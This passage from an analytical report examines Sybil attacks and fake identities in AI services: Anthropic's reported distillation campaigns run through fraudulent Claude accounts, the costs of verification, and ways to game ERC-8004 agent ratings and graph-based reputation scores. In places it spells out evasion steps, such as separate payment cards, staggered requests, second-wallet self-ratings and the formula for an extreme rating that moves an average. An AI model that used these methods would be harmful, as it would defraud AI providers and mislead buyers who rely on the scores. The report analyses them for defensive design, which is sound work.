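Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence," using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used the metadata to trace DeepSeek's requests to particular researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.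 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The content of the requests also helped reveal the coordination. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, do not look like the work of separate customers. Detecting this pattern requires comparing requests across accounts.

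Linking accounts in this way compensates for the weak sign-up check, because the company can treat 1,000 accounts as one party even after they have all passed it. But much of the evidence came from operators who were careless or trying to save money. An attacker can avoid leaving such evidence by using a separate payment card for each account, varying the prompts and staggering the requests, though these steps cost money or slow the work down. The method is also hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic described the types of evidence without publishing the underlying records, and it used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

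None of the three laboratories had publicly replied to the accusations when TechInformed covered them. Fortune (2026) compared the complaint with Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement over book copyrights. That comparison is relevant to whether Anthropic is well placed to object to distillation, but not to whether the accounts were fraudulent.

Besides tightening verification, Anthropic said it had built tools to detect coordinated accounts and distillation, had begun sharing technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, and was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. The problem continued despite these measures. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic told US senators about a further 25,000 fake accounts. Uren dates the activity from 22 April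 to 5 June and puts the total at 28.8 million exchanges, which comes to about 1,150 per account, or 26 a day.

By September, Anthropic had attributed an even larger number of exchanges to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. There were 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A peak isn't directly comparable with an average, and the accounts may have been of a different type. Still, some accounts could evidently make far more than 26 exchanges a day, so limits on each account can't fully explain why the earlier campaign used so many accounts. Having spares in case of bans, or staying inconspicuous, may have mattered more.

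The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports seven accused laboratories. The rise from three shows that large numbers of fraudulent accounts were still getting through, but it doesn't prove that the February measures failed, because better detection also finds more campaigns.

### What 24,000 identities cost

An identity check puts a price on each additional identity, and it deters an attacker only while that price is higher than what the identity is worth to them. Price is a useful measure of strength because it lets us compare very different defences, such as the cost of a phone verification with the resale price of a World ID (a credential issued after an iris scan) or the cost of a false rating in an open registry of agents.

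The figures below are only a guide, because the index gives average prices by country across many platforms and doesn't give a price for Claude. They cover only the phone check, not payment cards, forged documents or the price of using the model.

| | At the US price ($0.26) | At the Japanese price ($4.93) |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 verifications | $6,240 | $118,320 |
| Cost per exchange, over 16 million exchanges | 0.04 cents | 0.74 cents |

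An order of this size would probably not raise the US price much, because vendors keep millions of US verifications in stock. If the buyer used the vendor whose numbers worked 21% of the time and had to pay for every failure, the US total would rise to about $30,000.

Whether these sums would deter anyone depends on what the accounts are for. If a service gives each new account $5 of free credit, an operator with 24,000 accounts collects $120,000. After paying for the phone checks, the operator keeps almost $114,000 at the American price but only $1,680 at the Japanese price, and the other costs would easily exceed $1,680. The service could protect this offer by accepting only Japanese numbers.

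It would not protect Claude from a rival laboratory. Anthropic says distillation lets competitors acquire abilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. A cost of $118,000 is unlikely to deter a company with that much to gain and no legal way to buy access.

Early bans can make a cheap identity more expensive per exchange. If an account costs 26 cents to verify and lasts for 670 exchanges, verification adds 0.04 cents to each exchange. To raise that to 1 cent, the company would have to ban the account after 26 exchanges. If verification cost $4.93, the company could wait for about 490 exchanges and would have far more evidence. A higher price at sign-up therefore gives the company more time to detect abuse, even where the price alone deters nobody.

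Grey-market prices suggest that all these checks together still cost resellers too little to deter them. Uren reports that Chinese customers pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude. Resellers pay for accounts and phone numbers and can still undercut Anthropic, partly by harvesting free sign-up credits and selling conversation logs. Some of the discount comes from fraud, since some resellers charge for Claude but secretly supply a cheaper model.

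Uren doubts that the US government can shut this market down and sees more promise in penalising particular companies. Anthropic made a similar suggestion about Alibaba, which has American investors and operations and so has more to lose than its accounts. Such penalties would be accountability in the strict sense. But in June the US government held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. A company that knows who is behind the accounts may therefore still be unable to get them punished.

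### From people's accounts to agents

Most of the index's evidence comes from platforms built for people, but its prices also apply to agents that use ordinary accounts. The phone check happens once, at sign-up, and the vendor charges the same whether a person or a program later uses the account. At the index's average price of 10 cents per phone verification for X, someone could have bought one for each of Moltbook's roughly 17,000 owners for $1,700.

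The value of an account is harder to carry over to agents, because an extra fake account is worth more when an agent can run it. The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. As accounts get cheaper to run, a campaign that was once unprofitable because of the price of verification may become profitable, even if that price hasn't changed.

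Methods for linking accounts may also work less well. Coordinated timing and near-identical requests are suspicious when the customers are supposed to be separate people, but thousands of unrelated owners may run the same agent software with the same instructions, as they did on Moltbook. Similar behaviour would then be much weaker evidence that one principal controlled the accounts, though shared payment methods would still be informative.

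Requiring a phone number for every agent would not help either. The check costs honest people little because they already have the one number they need. But a company with 50 legitimate agents does not have 50 spare phones, so it would have to buy numbers just as an attacker does, and probably at a higher price because it would buy them legally.

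## ERC-8004: an open registry of agents with public ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for public lists of AI agents on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that anyone can read and, for a small fee, write to). The only identification needed to register an agent is a wallet address, the blockchain's equivalent of an account. No one is in a position to ask for anything more, such as a phone number. Anyone can create as many addresses as they like by generating a new private key for each.

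De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* in August 2025 so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without prior dealings. The three came from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation and Google. The first registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, followed about four days later. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, counts more than twenty networks that now have the registries.

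### What the three registries record

Each registry is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs the same way for every caller. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token. The blockchain stores the number, the token's owner, a wallet for receiving payments and a pointer to a registration file. The file contains the agent's name, description and the addresses where other software can reach it. An owner can keep the file on a web server or a file-sharing network, but most files are embedded in the pointer itself, which puts them on the blockchain too. An owner can also leave the pointer empty, and the contract doesn't check whether the file is accurate.

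Owners can sell these tokens. A sale clears the payment wallet but not the ratings, so Singh advises checking for changes of owner before trusting an agent's history. An operator with a bad record can register again for a small fee and start with no ratings, or buy a token that already has good ones.

The reputation registry is a contract that stores, for each rating, a number, up to two tags describing what the number measures (such as "uptime"), and whether the reviewer has withdrawn the rating. A longer review can go in a separate file off the blockchain. The blockchain's event log records the file's location and its hash, a fingerprint that would reveal later changes. Reviewers don't have to register.

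The validation registry is meant for work too important to leave to customer ratings. An agent's owner asks a named validator to check a particular job, and the validator posts a score from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or check evidence from secure hardware that the agent ran the promised code. The draft interface doesn't require the validator to be independent, so an owner could name another wallet they control as the validator.

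Nobody has been able to try the validation registry on the main networks. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as pending on all of them in April, and in September Singh wrote that its designers had withdrawn it for rework. Some companies offer substitutes, such as Nillion's validation service for ERC-8004 agents on its own network.

### One rule and a second wallet

The reputation contract rejects a rating if the wallet submitting it owns the agent or has the owner's permission to operate it. Any other wallet may rate the agent.

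An owner can get around the ban on rating their own agent by generating a new private key, sending a few cents to the new address to cover fees, and submitting the rating from there. The contract can only compare addresses, and the new one matches neither the owner's nor an operator's. Douceur described this weakness in 2002.

An earlier, stricter draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, from late 2025, limited ratings to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to sign an authorisation for each reviewer. In the proposal's discussion thread, also called *ERC-8004*, a contributor argued for dropping the authorisation because it discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil attacks.

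The contributor was right about self-promotion, since a dishonest owner would authorise their own wallets and could refuse to authorise unhappy customers. But the signature did stop people from attacking a competitor's score. The deployed contract has neither the signature nor the limit, so an attacker can now push any agent's average up or down.

### Who registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BSC and Base from launch until 13 May 2026. It found 173,473 registered agents: 32,343 on Ethereum, 90,145 on BSC and 50,985 on Base.

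Most registered agents had little beyond an ID number. On Ethereum 53% had no registration file, as did 37% on Base and 9% on BSC. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service, or roughly 12,000 agents across the three chains. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the researchers checked only that the file listed one, so the number of working agents is probably lower. They counted a file as valid only if one field matched exactly, but including services in non-compliant files raises the shares only to 3.5% on Ethereum, 5.2% on BSC and 15.9% on Base.

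BSC has far more valid files than the other two chains, largely because of copying. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC.

The registry has grown quickly since then. By October, the commercial tracker ASPERN had counted 941,317 registrations, 22% of them with a readable file (*independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*). ASPERN's count covers more networks than the earlier one, so growth doesn't account for all of the increase.

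Ownership was very concentrated on Ethereum and Base, where the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% and 54.9% of agents, compared with 12.1% on BSC. Xiong and colleagues also report Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when every wallet owns the same number of agents to nearly 1 when one wallet owns them all, of 0.733 on Ethereum, 0.708 on Base and 0.133 on BSC.

Some of the large holders were platforms registering agents for other people. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Olas, another platform, kept 605 agents in one contract, each linked to a different service. The owner of a wallet that registers thousands of agents may therefore operate few or none of them.

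This explains only part of the concentration. Xiong and colleagues examined the 50 largest recipients on each chain and could link about a fifth of those recipients' agents to platforms. None of the platforms they list was on Ethereum, where one unidentified wallet had received 2,500 agents. Nearly half of all Ethereum agents came from 446 transactions that each registered several agents.

The low figure for BSC isn't evidence of many independent owners either, because a Gini coefficient calculated over wallets counts each wallet as a separate owner. An operator who puts each agent in its own wallet therefore makes ownership look more equal. The 49,187 agents with the same description could belong to thousands of customers of one trading service, or to very few people.

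### Moving an average

The reputation registry has no official score. According to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a version of the contracts for the Filecoin network, the caller must list the reviewers to include, and the summary function returns a single value for them. Xiong and colleagues confirm that this value is a plain average. They analysed what happens when a caller includes every reviewer, which the standard warns against.

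Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, so that its ratings add up to *n* × *m*. An attacker who adds one rating of *x* changes the average to (*n* × *m* + *x*) / (*n* + 1). Setting this equal to a target *t* and solving for *x* gives the rating the attacker needs:

*x* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

If an agent has 10 ratings averaging 80, a single new rating of 245 (11 × 95 − 10 × 80) would raise its average to 95, and one of −580 would cut it to 20. The contract accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸ in either direction, so a long record does not protect an agent. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

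Capping ratings at 100 blocks this trick, but the attacker can add several top ratings instead. If *v* is the highest rating allowed, then after *k* ratings of *v* the average is (*n* × *m* + *k* × *v*) / (*n* + *k*). For this to reach the target, *k* must be at least

*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (*v* − *t*)

rounded up to a whole number. Raising the same agent from 80 to 90 takes 10 × 10 / 10, or ten ratings of 100. Raising it to 95 takes 30, because each extra rating of 100 has less effect as the average approaches the cap.

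Most agents have far fewer than ten ratings. Rated agents averaged 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. If an agent has a single rating of 80, one rating of 100 raises its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that one extra top rating would bring the median agent on each chain to 90, and that between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer top ratings to get there.

The attacker needs only one wallet, because the contract lets a wallet rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one wallet rated one agent 1,181 times.

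### Median against mean

A common way to limit the effect of extreme ratings is to use the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order. For example, the ten ratings 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 80, 82, 85, 88 and 90 have an average and a median of 80.

| Ratings the attacker adds | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| One of 245 | 95 | 80 |
| Five of 100 | 86.7 | 85 |
| Ten of 100 | 90 | 95 |
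| Eleven of 100 | 90.5 | 100 |

A single absurd rating doesn't move the median in this example. But ten ratings of 100 raise it further than they raise the mean, and an eleventh gives the attacker complete control of it. The median resists manipulation only while honest ratings are in the majority. For an agent with four honest ratings, five false ones are enough to control the median, and their cost is trivial.

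There is little sign that anyone has used the single-rating attack. Xiong and colleagues found 764 ratings above 100 on Base, but 730 of them were tagged "revenues" and apparently recorded money earned. The standard allows this, so an agent's average rating can mix dollars with review scores. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists $560 of revenue as 560 and a two-star review as 40, so an agent with one of each would have a meaningless average of 300.

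Filtering by tag helps only if everyone uses a tag the same way. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the tag "review" evidently scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so a good score of 4 out of 5 can look like a terrible score out of 100.

### What a false rating costs

A rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. The ten ratings in the example above would cost 55 cents on Ethereum or 2.7 cents on Base. At the median fee, someone could have reproduced all 122,798 ratings on Base for about $330. The average phone verification for an account on X costs 10 cents, about as much as 37 ratings on Base.

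Xiong and colleagues compared these fees with the money that agents receive through x402, a scheme for paying for web services one request at a time. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could trace at least one payment, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a false rating.

That ratio is a rough guide to the incentive to attack, because it compares the cost of an attack with an agent's past income. An attacker cares about the extra income a better score would bring, minus the cost of providing the service. The researchers also had to leave out payments made through shared wallets or a marketplace's escrow account, so some agents' true income is higher. They did not test whether buyers consider these scores.

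With sums this small, few people would bother to attack agents one at a time, though a script could cheaply rate thousands. The danger would grow if agents began to spend larger amounts based on ratings. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer who bases a payment decision directly on such a score could lose any amount, because the registry doesn't limit losses.

### Ratings without customers

Few of the ratings come with evidence that the reviewer used the agent. Xiong and colleagues looked in the attached files for a payment reference or a link to a task, and found neither for 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all ratings on BSC. Some customers might have left these out, so the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone the type of payment that x402 uses, and only 6.2% had. The others could have paid in other ways or used a free service, but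 that is unlikely to account for most of them.

The content of individual ratings also gives reason for doubt. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page in its online registry explorer, shows a score of 100 for an agent on Base, with the tag "gas-efficient" and a vague comment about agents earning reputations. About two hours earlier, according to another Quicknode entry, a different wallet had also given the agent 100, with the comment "Basically, Capminal's governance is clearer thanks to ERC-8004 attestations." Neither comment mentions anything the agent did.

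If ratings measured quality, an agent registered on two chains should do about equally well on both. For 159 agents with ratings on BSC and Base, the rank correlation between their two scores was 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is only limited evidence that the ratings don't measure quality, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to compare, and because reviewers on the two chains rated different things.

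### Following the money to the reviewers

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee for submitting a rating. Somebody has to send it that currency, and the transfer is public. Xiong and colleagues therefore grouped reviewers by the first address that funded them. If one reviewer had funded another, the researchers traced the funding back to its source. They also merged groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one.

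The method flagged most reviewers, and an even larger share of the ratings on BSC and Base:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

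Some of the groups are hard to explain innocently. On BSC, 20 reviewers funded by one address wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. They rated only 312 agents. Nearly three-quarters of their ratings were exactly 70, and 6,295 arrived within 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder gave three agents 90 ratings, most of them 100.

But a shared funder doesn't prove shared control. If two strangers withdraw cryptocurrency from the same exchange to new wallets, the exchange may well pay both from one of its own addresses. If both then rate an agent, the method puts them in the same group. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but mention no exclusion for exchanges, whose wallets can be ordinary addresses. A service that gives new users a little currency for fees would leave the same pattern, and Singh mentions as an advantage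 of the design that services could cover their users' fees.

The paper's payment data suggest that false positives could be common. On Base, 770 ratings came with a payment reference, and the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without one. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the references are worthless because anyone can type one in. Yet 669 of them contained a code that the researchers could match to a payment, and all but one of those payments went to the escrow account of a single marketplace. At least 600 flagged ratings therefore cited a real payment. The reviewers may have copied other people's payment codes or bought from their own agents, but they may also have been real customers of a marketplace that had funded their wallets.

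Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's average score by 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9.1 on BSC and 0.2 on Base. The drops are not what one would expect from widespread self-promotion, though these agents are a minority and may not be typical. Many of the flagged ratings on BSC and Base may have come from automated services that score every agent they find, or from people trying to look active. One principal would still control many reviewers, but not necessarily to promote anything.

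The method also misses coordinated reviewers. In the clearest case on Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. The 800 ratings would have cost about $2 in fees. Only one of the wallets made any transactions afterward. The main count excludes these wallets because it ignores funding from contracts. The researchers found the operator only by examining the funding transactions separately.

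An attacker who knows the method can avoid it by funding each wallet from a different source or, more easily, by withdrawing from a large exchange if the analysts ignore exchanges. If they don't ignore them, they will flag the exchange's ordinary customers too. RNWY describes further checks, such as whether a reviewer's wallet is new and whether it has done anything except leave reviews. A patient attacker can prepare for these checks by creating wallets early and making a few small transactions with each.

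Xiong and colleagues had no list of reviewers known to be independent, so the method's error rate is unknown. The percentages show how many reviewers share a source of funds, and the number of Sybil reviewers could be lower or higher. False ratings cost almost nothing, and real ones rarely come with proof of a transaction. These two findings are stronger evidence against relying on the ratings because they don't depend on who funded whom.

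### Leaving the filtering to others

ERC-8004 has never guaranteed that its ratings are reliable. The late-2025 draft says that "Sybil attacks are still possible" and that the protocol's contribution is to make ratings public in a common format. Other companies were expected to build reputation systems on top, for example by deciding which reviewers to trust. According to Singh, people discussing the proposal early on also worried that a single official score would invite gaming and give too much power to whoever calculated it.

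This is a reasonable division of work, since a buyer of medical advice and a buyer of weather data need different filters. But people can start using the ratings before good filters exist. Base already tells developers in its documentation that others can look up an agent's ratings before dealing with it. Xiong and colleagues found in May that the expected systems for rating reviewers had not yet appeared.

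Some services filter the ratings. The explorer run by Quicknode (2026) calculates its score only from values between 0 and 100 with approved tags. That would exclude the rating of 245 but accept the ten ratings of 100, because this kind of filter doesn't check who submitted a rating.

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard. Two would clarify what the records mean by defining a test that separates working agents from reserved names and by giving each tag a fixed unit and range. These changes would make the registry easier to use, but a Sybil attacker could comply with both.

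The third proposal is to replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, cap the values, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. It also gives more weight to agents with many distinct reviewers who can show evidence of a transaction. Without that evidence, an attacker can get around the limit on each reviewer by using more wallets.

The fourth recommendation is to tie each rating to a payment or task that the contract can verify. This would make a false rating more expensive, but by less than the payment, because an attacker can buy from their own agent and get most of the money back. If a marketplace keeps 10% of each sale, a $1 purchase costs the attacker 10 cents plus fees. The fifth recommendation is to make influence more expensive as the value at risk rises, either by weighting ratings by the amount paid or by requiring reviewers to put up stake. With weighting and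 the same 10% commission, an attacker would pay about $100 for the influence of $1,000 in purchases.

Only the last recommendation is an attempt to count principals directly. It would group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, cap each group's influence, and extend the ban on self-rating to every wallet in the owner's group. That would stop owners from simply using a second wallet to rate their own agents. But if reviewers were grouped by funding alone, customers of a large exchange might have to share a single reviewer's influence, while an attacker with several funding sources would count as several people. Verified identity avoids this problem only if someone checks that each person has just one.

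The researchers sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper in response to the team's comments. As of September, Singh still described the standard as a draft whose interfaces might change, and said the official deployment included only the identity and reputation registries.

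## Ranking agents by who vouches for them: proofs and simulations

ERC-8004 leaves it to others to turn raw ratings into scores that buyers can trust. One approach is to weight each rating by the standing of whoever gave it, much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranked a web page by the links it received from well-linked pages. If a thousand new wallets rated one another highly, those ratings would count for little, because nobody of standing had vouched for the wallets. If this worked, a market could resist Sybil attacks without checking who was behind any agent.

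### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. They model the network as a fixed graph in which each node is a participant and each arrow records how much one participant trusts another. A reputation function uses only this graph to give every node a score. It is symmetric, by Traupman's definition, if relabelling the nodes leaves the reputations unchanged.

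The attacker may replace their own node with any number of nodes and draw any arrows among them, but can't create trust from anyone else. The function is Sybilproof if this never gives the attacker an identity that ranks at least as high as somebody who used to rank above them. A function that gives everybody the same score can't be manipulated, but it doesn't rank anyone, so the theorem has to exclude it.

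A network of five agents shows why the result holds. A trusts B with a weight of 4 and C with a weight of 3. B trusts D with 3, while C trusts D with 2 and the attacker, X, with 1. Suppose the scoring function ranks D above X. X then creates five new identities and has them vouch for one another in exactly the pattern of the original five. The graph now has two identical halves, and swapping their names would leave it unchanged, so a symmetric function must give D and its copy, D′, the same score. X controls D′, so it has an identity that scores as high as D. The same argument works for any symmetric function.

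### Starting from someone trusted

The copying trick fails if the calculation starts from a particular participant, such as A, because a copy of A is not the starting point. Cheng and Friedman also described functions of this kind, based on paths or flows through the graph, and gave conditions under which they are Sybilproof. One example is maximum flow, which treats each arrow as a pipe whose capacity is its weight and measures how much water could flow from A to a given node. D can receive 5 units, 3 through B and 2 through C. X can receive only 1, the capacity of the pipe from C to X.

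| | Total trust received | Maximum flow from A |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 5 |
| X, before copying | 1 | 1 |
| D′, the copy of D | 5 | 0 |
| D′, after X vouches for it with a weight of 1,000 | 1,005 | 1 |

No pipe leads from A into the copied half, so D′ starts at 0. X can add a pipe of any size to D′, but the water must first get from C to X, so D′ can't score more than 1. The same limit applies to every other identity X creates. X can't lower D's score either, because adding pipes never reduces what the existing ones can carry.

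These scores are specific to A, and B would calculate different ones, so there is no single public ranking. A newcomer who trusts nobody yet can't calculate any scores.

The limit also applies to each identity separately. X could create 1,000 identities that each score 1. This wouldn't mislead a buyer looking for the best seller, but it would give X 1,000 votes on a site that gives a vote to everyone who scores at least 1. Sending all the flows at once would make the 1,000 identities share one unit, but honest participants would also have to share capacity. So whether a system is Sybilproof depends on what counts as a gain. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* shows that an earlier impossibility result no longer holds under a more rigorous definition of the attacker's benefit.

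Starting from a trusted node doesn't always stop Sybils from raising a score. Some systems start a random walk at A, follow arrows at random with, say, a 15% chance of stopping at each step, and score nodes by how often the walk visits them. X trusts nobody, so a walk that reaches X normally visits it once. If X and a single copy point only at each other, the walk bounces between them and visits X about 3.6 times on average (1 / (1 − 0.85²)). *MeritRank* (2022), which modifies both flow-based and walk-based scores, aims only to limit what an attacker gains from Sybils.

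### Why links used to be harder to get

Researchers tried to use similar ideas to find fake accounts on social networks. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), systems such as SybilGuard and SybilRank assume that honest users are well connected to one another and that few links join them to fake accounts. Short random walks from known honest users should then rarely reach a fake account. A ten-step walk has about a 1% chance of reaching one if one link in a thousand leads to a fake, but a 65% chance if one link in ten does.

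The assumption was already doubtful for people. Later work found that methods of this type fail against attacks at the edge of the network, where honest users may also have few links.

A link is evidence of trust only if it takes an attacker some effort to get, so links made by software are weaker evidence than friendships on a social network. A friendship usually takes some acquaintance, and a person can manage only so many. In the design proposed in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, an agent broadcasts a summary of its task, and other agents that judge the task relevant ask to connect. The agents check identity and reputation before they cooperate, but an operator with 1,000 agents can answer every broadcast. If each completed job creates a link, the operator can collect links to honest agents as fast as it can do small jobs well.

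### Trust that follows payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore used payments as links. The research was a project of Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents mostly use for x402 payments. The data cover 66.1 million such payments from March to August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent.

The calculation starts with the providers a buyer has already paid. Trust passes from those providers to their other customers, then to new providers those customers have paid. An attacker who wants to promote a fake provider needs fake customers who have paid a real provider the buyer has also paid. Payments between the attacker's own wallets cost only fees, but payments to the real provider cost the full amount. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker who spends *m* dollars at the buyer's known providers can't get a score above *m*,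 however many wallets they create.

Pure maximum flow predicted buyers' choices poorly. No score can exceed what the buyer has spent, and many candidates reach that limit, so 78% of buyers saw ties. The researchers therefore tried looser versions. The best, "amplified flow", increases the capacity of the link from the buyer to a known provider for every other customer of that provider who has also paid the candidate. They compared these ratings with a simple count of the candidate's customers and with collaborative filtering, which counts only customers who share a provider with the buyer.

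| | Buyers whose next new provider ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place with all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow improves on collaborative filtering without requiring an identity check. It predicts about as well and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. But the $8,259 cost is only about $10 per buyer, or 20% of what these buyers had spent. Taking first place with only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost $291. An attacker could recover that by winning a small part of the buyer's future business. The cost figures also count all the money as lost, although the attacker receives services for it.

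The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already pays. An attacker could get around this by first selling the buyer something cheap and genuine. Suppose the buyer spends $1 on it. Fake customers can then pay the same provider, and the attacker keeps the money. Under pure maximum flow, the buyer's own payment limits the trust that can pass through that provider to $1. Amplified flow, the change that makes the rating useful, raises this limit with each fake customer, so 1,000 of them could raise it to $1,000.

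The accuracy figures measure what buyers paid for next, which may not be what served them best. They also describe a small minority of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day sample. Only 3,656 bought anything in the following month, and 813 of those tried an established provider that was new to them.

### AgentRank-UC and the well-behaved clique

In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) proposed AgentRank-UC, a single ranking for everyone, where "UC" stands for usage and competence. Agents report how often they called other agents and how well those agents performed, and a central index turns the reports into two scores.

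The usage scores, *x*, solve the PageRank equation *x* = α*P*ᵀ*x* + (1 − α)*v*. *P* contains the share of each agent's calls that went to every other agent, and *v* is a baseline that gives every agent some visibility. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the calls matter relative to the baseline. The competence scores, *y*, come from a similar equation that gives more weight to successful, good, fast, cheap and safe work. An agent's final score is proportional to *x*ᵖ × *y*¹⁻ᵖ, where *p* sets the balance between usage and competence. With *p* at one half, an agent with a usage score of 0.04 and a competence score of 0.01 ties with one that has 0.02 for both.

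Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested this against collusion by simulating a market in which a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents mostly called one another. After 36 rounds, they measured the clique's share of the total ranking score and the true competence of the ten highest-ranked agents outside the clique. The ranges below cover three types of task.

| Ranking by | Clique's share | Competence of top ten others |
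|---|---|---|
| Usage alone | 0.14–0.17 | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.11–0.12 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence alone | 0.08–0.09 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Raw success rate | 0.06–0.07 | 0.87–0.88 |

Compared with ranking by usage alone, AgentRank-UC reduced the clique's average share by about a quarter, and ignoring usage reduced it by nearly half. Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that usage helps when performance data are sparse or noisy. That may be true, but in this test usage was mainly a signal the clique could inflate.

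The simulated clique also reported its members' failures accurately. The result of each call depended on the true ability of the agent receiving it, even when both agents belonged to the clique, so the colluders inflated only the number of calls. Real colluders would report failed calls as successes. Krishanamachari and Rajesh list this threat and propose auditing 1–5% of the caller–agent pairs in each period and letting the called agent confirm the number of calls. Confirmation will not catch an attacker who controls both agents, because their counts will match.

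With the default baseline, which is equal for all agents, AgentRank-UC is a symmetric function, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove only a loose limit on collusion. If *s* is the colluders' share of the baseline, their share of the usage score lies between (1 − α)*s* and α + (1 − α)*s*. With α = 0.85, a common choice for PageRank, and 10 colluders among 100 agents, that share can be anywhere from 1.5% to 86.5%. If the colluders add 900 identities, the range becomes 13.7% to 98.7%, so they get at least 13.7% even if no honest agent ever calls them.

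The paper's remedy is to give verified agents a larger baseline. That would help, but only because somebody had checked who the agents were.

### A limit on each identity

*Deliberative Curation*, the protocol for shared knowledge bases, instead gives each new identity only a minimal voting weight. Its author, Steven Johnson, concedes that thousands of easily created identities could still outvote the trusted agents. If a newcomer's vote counts for 0.01 and a trusted agent's for 0.8, it takes 4,000 newcomers to match 50 trusted agents. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) had similarly conceded that its limit on the damage from each dishonest user was too loose to discourage an attacker with many identities.

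The protocol's rules make the limit less relevant than it looks. Newcomers can't review entries, so their votes don't matter until they are promoted, when each gets a normal vote and the limit no longer applies. Promotion requires a record of good contributions. Johnson notes that this takes more work as the number of identities grows, but a language model can write 1,000 short, correct entries with little effort. By default the protocol accepts an entry if nobody objects within a few hours, although newcomers' entries are supposed to get extra scrutiny.

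Johnson also relies on EigenTrust, a method that spreads trust outward from approved agents, and argues that attackers can't create trust that comes from outside their own group. But in his version, an agent with no positive history spreads its trust equally over everyone, so if nine in ten identities are fake, they receive nine-tenths of that agent's trust. He concludes that the protocol also needs limits on creating identities, registration costs for operators and detection of suspicious behaviour.

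### When a few agents sway the rest

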